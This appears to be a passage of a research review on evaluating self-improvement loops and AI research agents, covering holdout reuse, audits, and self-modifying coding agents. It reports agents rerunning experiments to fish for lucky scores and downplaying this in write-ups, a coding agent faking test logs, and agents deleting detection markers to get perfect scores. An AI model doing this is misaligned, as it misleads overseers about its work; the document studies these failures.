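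Two methods from 2015 deal with this by limiting what the evaluator reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can query the holdout only through the algorithm. If the training and holdout scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. For example, with a threshold of about 4 points, if the training score is 80% and the holdout score is 78%, the algorithm would return 80%. If the holdout score is 71%, it would return something close to 71%.

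The algorithm stops returning answers when the budget runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the algorithm can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows roughly four times as many.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar defence for machine-learning competitions, where teams can fit their entries to the leaderboard by submitting repeatedly. The Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from tiny changes. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about eight times as many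 items. Several agents that share their findings and query the same test set separately are probably equivalent to a participant with several accounts.

An improvement loop can reveal even less about the test set to the proposer. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, a method that tells the proposer only which candidate, if any, the loop accepted. The proposer gets its detailed feedback from other data. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions, and REUSE makes its acceptance test strict enough to cover every sequence that could have occurred.

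Limiting the chance of any false acceptance over a whole run takes a lot of data. With four candidates per round and a 5% limit, a candidate in the first round needs at least nine wins and no losses. A candidate in the tenth round, after two acceptances, needs at least 26 wins.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on loops that improved a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, with 2,000 or 10,000 test items. Under other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements, while REUSE accepted none. The final classifier's accuracy with REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best competing methods. As in Shawn's experiment with the 1.5B model, keeping bad changes out of the record did not make the final product noticeably better.

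Hiding the test items from the proposer reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 60 test items, Hamm and Zhang measured an overstatement of 6.8 points when the proposer took its examples from the test set, and 4.6 points when it did not. With 240 items, the overstatement was about 1 point either way. In that experiment, using more test items therefore reduced the bias more than hiding them did.

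A loop that has reused its test items can still get a fairer score at the end. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN, which freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search and splits a separate pool of items in half. It uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other half to score the weighted mixture. It then averages the result over ten different splits and estimates the uncertainty.

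Across two subjects, two search methods and eleven models, the usual practice of choosing and scoring the winner on the same items gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than SIREN's reference value. Part of that difference comes from SIREN's weighting rather than luck. In the main experiments, SIREN gives a candidate that scores 10 points higher only about 11% more weight, so its result is close to the shortlist's average, and the best candidate may really be better than that. Same-data scores were only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than scores from a simple split, in which the winner is chosen on one half of the items and scored on the other. Someone who plans to use a single winner should report its score on held-out items. SIREN suits someone who wants to know how well the shortlist performs as a whole.

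### A procedure for accepting changes

None of these studies tested the following steps together, but each step follows from their results.

1. Divide the test items into three groups before the run. The proposer sees failures from the feedback set, the acceptance rule uses the selection set, and nothing touches the audit set until the end.
2. Run a short pilot and score its candidates on as many items as possible. This shows how much they differ (*s*), how often they disagree with the incumbent (*v*), and whether they help on average. If most make things worse, keep the first good one and consider stopping there.
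3. Choose the size of the selection set. With *n* = *v* ÷ *s*² items, half of the variance in measured gains comes from real differences. In the worked example that is 125 items. With far fewer, the loop mostly selects luck.
4. Choose the rule according to the cost of a mistake. If changes are easy to undo and each version keeps its score on a fixed set, accepting any improvement is a reasonable default. If scores are redrawn each round, require a gain of at least one standard error. If a harmful change would reach users or be hard to undo, use a paired test or a method that controls errors over the whole run, with enough items for realistic gains to pass.
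5. Tell the proposer only whether the loop accepted its candidate, and give it detailed feedback from the feedback set.
6. If some kinds of task must not get worse, compare each of them with its level at the start of the run.
7. At the end, score the starting version and the final version on the audit set, and report the difference with its standard error.

Hu and Tang tested the last step with 64 audit items. Scoring two versions on these items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The gains reported by the loops were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points.

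An error of about 6 points is still as large as many of the gains reported for loops. The audit's standard error is √(*v* ÷ *m*), where *m* is the number of items and *v* now describes the disagreement between the starting and final versions. If they disagree on 20% of items, 64 items give a standard error of 5.6 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 500 items. Like the trading loop's holdout, an audit set can be used only once, so the next report needs new items.

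## Checking that gains carry over to real work

An audit set shows how much better the final version does on new items of the same kind. Anyone who wants to use that version also needs to know which changes produced the gain and whether it would recur in another training run, on a larger model, or for real users. Answering these questions takes more tests after the loop has stopped.

### Checks after the loop stops

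Begin by rerunning the final version from scratch, with new random seeds and nothing left over from the search except the code. The old version needs the same number of new runs, because its recorded score may have been lucky or unlucky too. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s* and each version gets *n* runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*). A real gain of *g* is then twice its standard error when

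*n* = 8*s*² ÷ *g*²

With *s* = 0.002 bits per byte, a gain of 0.002 needs eight runs of each version, and a gain of 0.001 needs 32.

Speed contests often require more runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* ran each solution 200 times. The old and new versions also have to meet the same standard. Prime Intellect, an AI company, started its agents from a training recipe that a leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps. The recipe needed 3,290 steps under the company's stricter test, so comparing against the leaderboard's figure would have understated every later gain by 40 steps.

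A clean rerun can also expose gains that appeared only in the quick tests an agent used while it worked. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research project, with a quick score they could check as often as they liked. The researchers then kept only the edited code, ran it from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and scored the result with an evaluator the agents had never seen. In 124 of 290 attempts, the edited algorithm did worse than the original under the same procedure.

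Removing the accepted changes one at a time shows which of them matter. For the 15 changes in autoresearch's early run, this means testing the full version and 15 copies that each lack one change. Running each version eight times takes 128 runs, or nearly 11 hours at five minutes a run, which is longer than the 83 experiments that found the changes. If two changes do the same job, removing either one alone makes no difference, so a version without both needs to be tested before anyone deletes them.

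The next test uses conditions that weren't part of the loop, such as a larger model or data from a later date. Autoresearch's changes passed a test of this kind when they sped up a model twice as deep. The final version should also be compared with the best human-made version and with a simple alternative given the same budget, since a loop can improve greatly on a poor starting point and still produce a worse result than an expert could in an afternoon.

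Someone should also read and run the final change, because an agent's description of its work may not match the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An agent editor read the code of three submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between code and claim in all three. In one, a script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

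Another editor in that experiment turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. These tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A reviewer's sense of which problems are serious is therefore a poor guide to which ones to test.

### Training methods for ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied most of these checks to a loop at Anthropic. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with harmful requests).

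For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and read one another's results. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any score, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks of that failure. On each one it calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

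and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets a geometric mean of zero, although an ordinary average would be 60%. The agents therefore had to improve every benchmark.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. Those percentages come from the benchmarks the loop was optimising, so they may be too high. On a held-out benchmark, the leading method still beat the original model for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose one method per failure for further testing, so that benchmark also became a selection set.

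The chosen methods were tested with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge grades the conversations. Models using the methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Optimising for several benchmarks probably helped, because the gains did not carry over when the loop optimised for only one.

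The check for lost abilities was weaker. The evaluator rejected a method only if its score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell clearly below the original model's. With only 200 instruction-following prompts, this check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. But if the methods had no real effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in 200 tries, even after accounting for the fact that several methods share original models. The methods probably make these models worse at following instructions.

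#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with a published paper on at least one of the failures, had up to eight hours to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and ran the training with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

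The comparison favored the agents. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If attempts were spread evenly over 48 hours, the agents had seen about 20 results after 6.4 hours. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities, so the human ideas were easy to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

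The best-known figures exaggerate the difference further because they compare the best of the agents' many attempts with a human average. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

The comparison is better evidence about cost. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that participants received. Five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960 in model calls, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs. For that price, the agents tested about 150 methods. They did not need a person to give them a starting idea, since they did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own as in 30 runs that started from a human's.

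A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. One such rerun, of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result. Retesting with new seeds would remove an advantage gained by luck.

#### From small models to a production model

In an earlier Anthropic project, agents' success on small models did not carry over to a production model. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, they recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher, while human researchers recovered 23%. The same method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

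The newer study came closer. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best set, with roughly 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the loop was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks, which a production model would normally need.

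### Asking for a new method

Anthropic's agents mostly adapted techniques from published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a harder test in which the research group Epoch AI told agents to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

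By a generous measure, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gain that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both agents nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the best scores. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. Both agents also explained their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. Removing the supposed innovation and rerunning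 the rest is a direct way to test whether it caused the gain.

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it, and searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the agents struggled to make a known idea work. The evidence covers only one human innovation, though, and another might be easier to rediscover or rebuild.

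Chi and colleagues' broader test suggests that agents often avoid new methods. Of 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and changed things like settings and running times. These averaged 0.126 on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, while submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226. Giving the models more reasoning effort raised the share that tried such changes from 8% to 64%. Some of the difference in scores may come from stronger models being more likely to change how the model learns, but the result suggests that an agent's tendency to avoid new methods can limit a loop as much as its ability does.

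### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's input data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for model calls and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

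They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well. The agents fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

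The agents failed at deciding what the experiments meant and what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, said it was "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no usable signal exists. The agents in Maier's account made the same mistake. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was none.

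The agents submitted their drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism did not help much. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unused. The AI reviewers might work as the evaluator in such a loop, but this experiment can't show whether they would, because it included no good paper for them to accept.

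These agents showed no significant reward hacking, unlike those in InnovationEval. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. They may have behaved differently because they had no single score to maximize, though the tasks and models also differed.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness failed in nearly all the same ways, so the choice of model or harness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

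### Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran more than 220 autoresearch experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book-recommendation system. One part gives every book a position in a mathematical space, so that the system can recommend a book's nearest neighbours. Its score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest neighbours of a book they bought. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

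The system in use scored 2.82%, and a version that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks scored 3.79%. The loop's headline score of 6.90%, or 1.82 times the hand-tuned score, was its best result across 11 dates. Its average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned score, so the headline gain is 30% larger than the average gain. The improvement held on all 11 dates.

A loop that could change only settings and architecture reached only 3.73%, slightly below the engineers' version. An agent that could rewrite the whole training script reached 4.17%. Adding a second agent to repair bugs before each run raised the score to 5.48%, and adding a third, which suggested a new direction whenever progress stalled, raised it to 6.90%. Later stages also built on earlier discoveries, so these increases don't measure exactly how much each agent contributed.

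The final version kept several changes to the training method and a new way of describing each book by the books people buy with it. The most surprising change made 5.8 times as many books available for recommendation, though it did not raise the score. Only about 17% of books had any purchase data, and the hand-tuned version left out the rest. An agent noticed this during an unrelated experiment and added a fallback that places the other books using their text. It could spot the problem because its instructions included statistics about the data.

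The second part of the system sorts books into nested groups. Its main score, which measures how similar the books in each group are, rose from 0.348 to 0.735. The agent found that it could raise this score by making the groups smaller, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The team added limits and further measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three targets. A researcher concluded that no setting would meet them all and designed a separate processing step outside the model.

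The paper has no results from customers. Online pilots of both systems were under way, but the team had not yet shown that gains in either score lead to better outcomes for users. It had chosen both scores because they had tended to rise and fall with the measures Amazon uses online. That is a reason for optimism, but a live test is still needed.

Technical failures ruined 18% of the experiments on the first system, and 11 of 30 in one run on the second, where the evaluator kept timing out until a person intervened. Agents also repeated known mistakes. One tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, despite instructions that this did not work. The team estimates that the loop saved about eight weeks of engineering, but that total includes the time engineers would have spent on the loop's own failed and repeated runs, so it is weak evidence of a saving.

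### When the score stands for the goal

These projects differ less in how well the agents wrote code than in how much of the goal a score could capture.

| Work | What the score measured | What people still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing alignment failures | Behaviour on several benchmarks | Which behaviours matter, and whether unmeasured abilities got worse |
| Inventing a training method | Improvement over an existing method | Whether the method was new and had caused the gain |
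| Answering a research question | Nothing reliable | Whether the evidence answered the question, and when to start again |
| Recommending books | Whether neighbours included the next purchase | Whether customers would be better off |
| Grouping books | Similarity within groups | Whether people could use the groups |

A score is a safe target when raising it is nearly the same as achieving the goal. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule at Google is an example, because the computing capacity it recovers is the goal. More often the score only stands in for the goal, and using several different measures is then safer than using one, as Chen and colleagues found. In their study, results on Petri, a separate test, improved as scores on the optimised benchmarks rose, which is better evidence that gains carry over than a high score alone.

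Judgement matters most when someone has to change the goal or abandon the approach. Amazon's agent could search for better groups but never checked whether the target was right, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept improving papers that needed a new design. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work at the company, where AI systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

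Agents can still fail at tasks that have a clear score. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, even though tests and timings can measure much of that work. Newer models also fall short on ordinary jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

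Before starting a long loop, a team can check its scoring method against past versions whose real results it already knows. If the scores put five such versions in the right order, that is unlikely to be luck, since a random order would be right only 1 time in 120. The loop may still raise the score in ways that none of the old versions did, so the winning version also needs a live test. Giving it to a small share of users while the rest keep the old version shows whether the gain is real and limits the harm if it is not.

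## Letting an agent rewrite itself

Amazon's loop changed a recommendation system but not the agent that proposed the changes. The idea of self-modification, in which an agent edits itself, long predates language models. Most of the systems described here keep the language model fixed and change only the harness around it.

### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It searches for a proof that a change to its code will help it achieve its goal, and makes the change only if it finds one. Because it relies on proofs instead of tests, it can't adopt a change that merely tested well by chance.

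Nobody can write such proofs for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests, which sounds useful. But a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the model was trained. Later systems therefore make the change and measure what happens, using what *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls "executable feedback where such proofs are unavailable". A test covers only a sample of tasks, however, so a self-modifying loop faces the same noise and reward hacking as any other loop.

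The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP, 2023) was an early system of this kind. It takes a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and runs that program on its own code. STOP scores each version of the improver by the quality of the programs it produces, which directly measures how well it improves programs. Most later systems instead score the agent on ordinary programming tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

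The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, starts with one simple coding agent. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other viewed and edited files but could only replace a whole file at a time. Each of the 80 iterations produced one new agent:

1. The loop chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
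2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the benchmark's private tests and their results. It picks one general improvement and describes it as a feature request.
3. The parent treats the request as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, it tries another 140.
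5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The loop discards all others.

The score therefore plays no part in whether the loop keeps an agent, only in how often that agent becomes a parent. For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, the chance of selection is proportional to

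1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine children and the weaker still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from focusing entirely on one branch.

Because o1 saw the private tests, a feature request could have contained answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 for improvements that would work on any project, and they found no memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes.

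#### What the agent gained

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the difference between the two gains is probably the winner's curse, since the loop had used the 50 tasks to compare agents.

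The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also began to make several attempts at a task, have another model choose the best one, and keep a record of what had already failed. Repeated attempts can raise a score without any other change to the harness, and none of the baselines gave the starting agent the same number of attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts.

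Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No loop (starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The last two rows show that a loop gains almost nothing if it always builds on its latest version, because one bad edit weakens every later edit. Always building on the best agent avoids most of that problem, so comparing the full DGM with that approach is the fairer test of the archive. The full DGM scored 10 points higher on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot.

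Most of the improvement did not depend on the agent rewriting itself. The version without self-modification, in which the starting agent wrote every edit, still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot.

These comparisons are fairly noisy. An agent had to pass 40% on the first 60 tasks to be tested on more, so some of the lower SWE-bench scores probably come from only 60 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 6 points. The Polyglot result is steadier, with three runs of the full DGM averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

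#### Transfer, cost and the benchmark's decline

Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the starting harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. The newer model had done no better than the older one with the starting harness, so that harness was probably limiting its performance. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. But the harness evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised two Claude models' scores on that benchmark by only about one point.

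One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred what the paper calls "significant API costs". Newer models have made such experiments cheaper. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the DGM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about 43 hours for an estimated $45.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a measure. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions. The rise from 20% to 50% is still a comparison of two harnesses with the same model, but it is weak evidence of how good such an agent would be today. In Ren and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the DGM's starting harness, before any self-modification.

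#### Faked test results

Sakana AI's account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, also describes an agent cheating. The agent was supposed to check its code by running unit tests. Instead of running them, it wrote a log that made it look as if they had run and passed. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers tried to use the loop to fix this. They added markers to the agent's tool use, wrote a scoring function that used the markers to detect made-up results, and asked the DGM to improve that score. Many of its solutions reduced the problem. But some versions removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, which made the detector report success and gave one version a perfect score.

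The researchers caught this by reading the archive, which records every change to every agent. The detector was vulnerable because it relied on markers the agent could delete. In autoresearch, the evaluator can sit in a separate file, but a self-modifying agent may also control the logs the evaluator reads. A recorder outside the agent's code would be harder to fool because it could log which commands actually ran.

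### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent with a high score is a good parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a 2025 design from the Saudi university KAUST, instead rates a possible parent by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its descendants solve 30 of 80. Agent B solves 10 of 20, and its descendants solve 56 of 80. A is the better programmer, and the DGM would favour it if both had the same number of children. The HGM would usually favour B, because B and its descendants have solved 66 of 100 tasks, compared with 42 for A and its descendants.

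The HGM draws a plausible success rate for each family from a probability distribution based on these totals. A family with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high rate and gets another chance. The HGM also tests agents on a few tasks at a time and decides at each step whether to run another test or create another agent. The DGM puts every working agent through the same early stages of testing.

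*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that HGM's creators proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of this family measure could do everything Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. A real loop has only an estimate from a limited number of tests, so the theorem gives a reason to use the measure but doesn't guarantee that any particular edit will help.

Ren and colleagues compared the two designs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the HGM raised the score from 60.0% to 88.3% and the DGM raised it to 86.7%, a difference of one task. The HGM's clearer advantage was speed, as it took about 16 hours and the DGM took about 43. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the HGM was again faster but scored slightly lower, at 48.3% compared with the DGM's 50.0%.

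### Learning from several failures at once

In both designs, the agent edits itself after seeing a single failed attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell a real weakness from an accident. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the HGM's search method but can give the agent more to compare.

One new kind of edit starts from two of the agent's own attempts at different tasks. For example, if the agent ran out of time on both because it kept checking whether a program had finished, the fault is probably in its general way of working. The other new kind starts from attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches of the archive. If only one succeeded, the agent that failed looks for a useful habit in the successful attempt and writes its own version of it. Both comparisons use attempts from tests the loop has already run, so neither requires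 extra tests.

Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel and Huxley versions the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, used in the search | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after a search on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
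| SWE-bench Multilingual, after a search on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the design, because the search never used those benchmarks. The evolved Polyglot harness also scored 96.9% on the full set of 225 exercises with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

It is less clear how much the new edits contributed. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across branches. The version without comparisons across branches scored lower than the HGM, which got 77.9%, even though it still had one of the new edits and the HGM had neither. Luck could easily explain such a difference, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

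### Improving without running the benchmark

Running the benchmark on every new agent takes most of the time and money in these loops. Ren and colleagues' method, ELITE, doesn't run the benchmark during the search. In each round, a language model reads the agent's code, identifies seven limitations and proposes a fix for each. The agent makes each change on a separate copy of itself. Automatic checks remove copies that lack a required function or don't compile.

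The model then reads the remaining versions and looks for changes that work well together. It writes one new agent that combines them, and the loop keeps that agent if it passes a stricter set of checks. The checks include trial runs of the agent's tool calls and main program, but no benchmark tasks. In one case, the model combined a change that let the agent read all of a command's output with another that showed whether the command had succeeded.

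The table compares the three methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each score is an average of three runs. During the search, the DGM and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks, but no method used the other two benchmarks.

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
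| Benchmark tasks run in the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43 | 16 | 5 |
| Estimated cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other methods on the tasks those methods had used and did better on tasks that no method had used. In a more direct comparison, Ren and colleagues kept the seven separate edits but, instead of combining changes, chose the edit that scored highest on 30 of the Pro tasks. The final agent scored 91.7% on Pro but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. They ran this version only once, but we would expect this pattern if selection by score favours changes that suit the selection tasks, which may explain why ELITE did better on the unused tasks.

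ELITE's success may also depend on a starting agent with obvious faults. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven separate edits each raised the Pro score from 60.0% to at least 76.7%. When almost any sensible edit brings such a large gain, there is little need for tests to choose between edits. The seventh edit cut the score to 3.3%, even though it had passed the automatic checks. ELITE also helped a more established agent, mini-swe-agent, raising its Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3% with Claude Opus 5.5, but that took six accepted versions.

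Without the automatic checks, the average score on the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Even with them, the score in one run fell after two of the five accepted updates, and the loop had no way to detect this. Anyone using this method still needs to test the final agent, and preferably each accepted version, before relying on it.

### Editing the harness or simply trying again

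An evolved harness can score higher than the original and still be a poor use of money. A loop that tests five harnesses on the same tasks also makes five attempts at each task, and some of those attempts would have succeeded with the original harness. Wang and colleagues compared harness editing with plain retries, giving each the same number of attempts.

The experiments used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). Every method started from a harness with a single shell tool and had five attempts per task. One form of harness editing developed a single harness for all tasks, and the other a separate harness for each. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

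| Method | No tests available | Solved within five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five parallel attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each shown the previous one | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness edited for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
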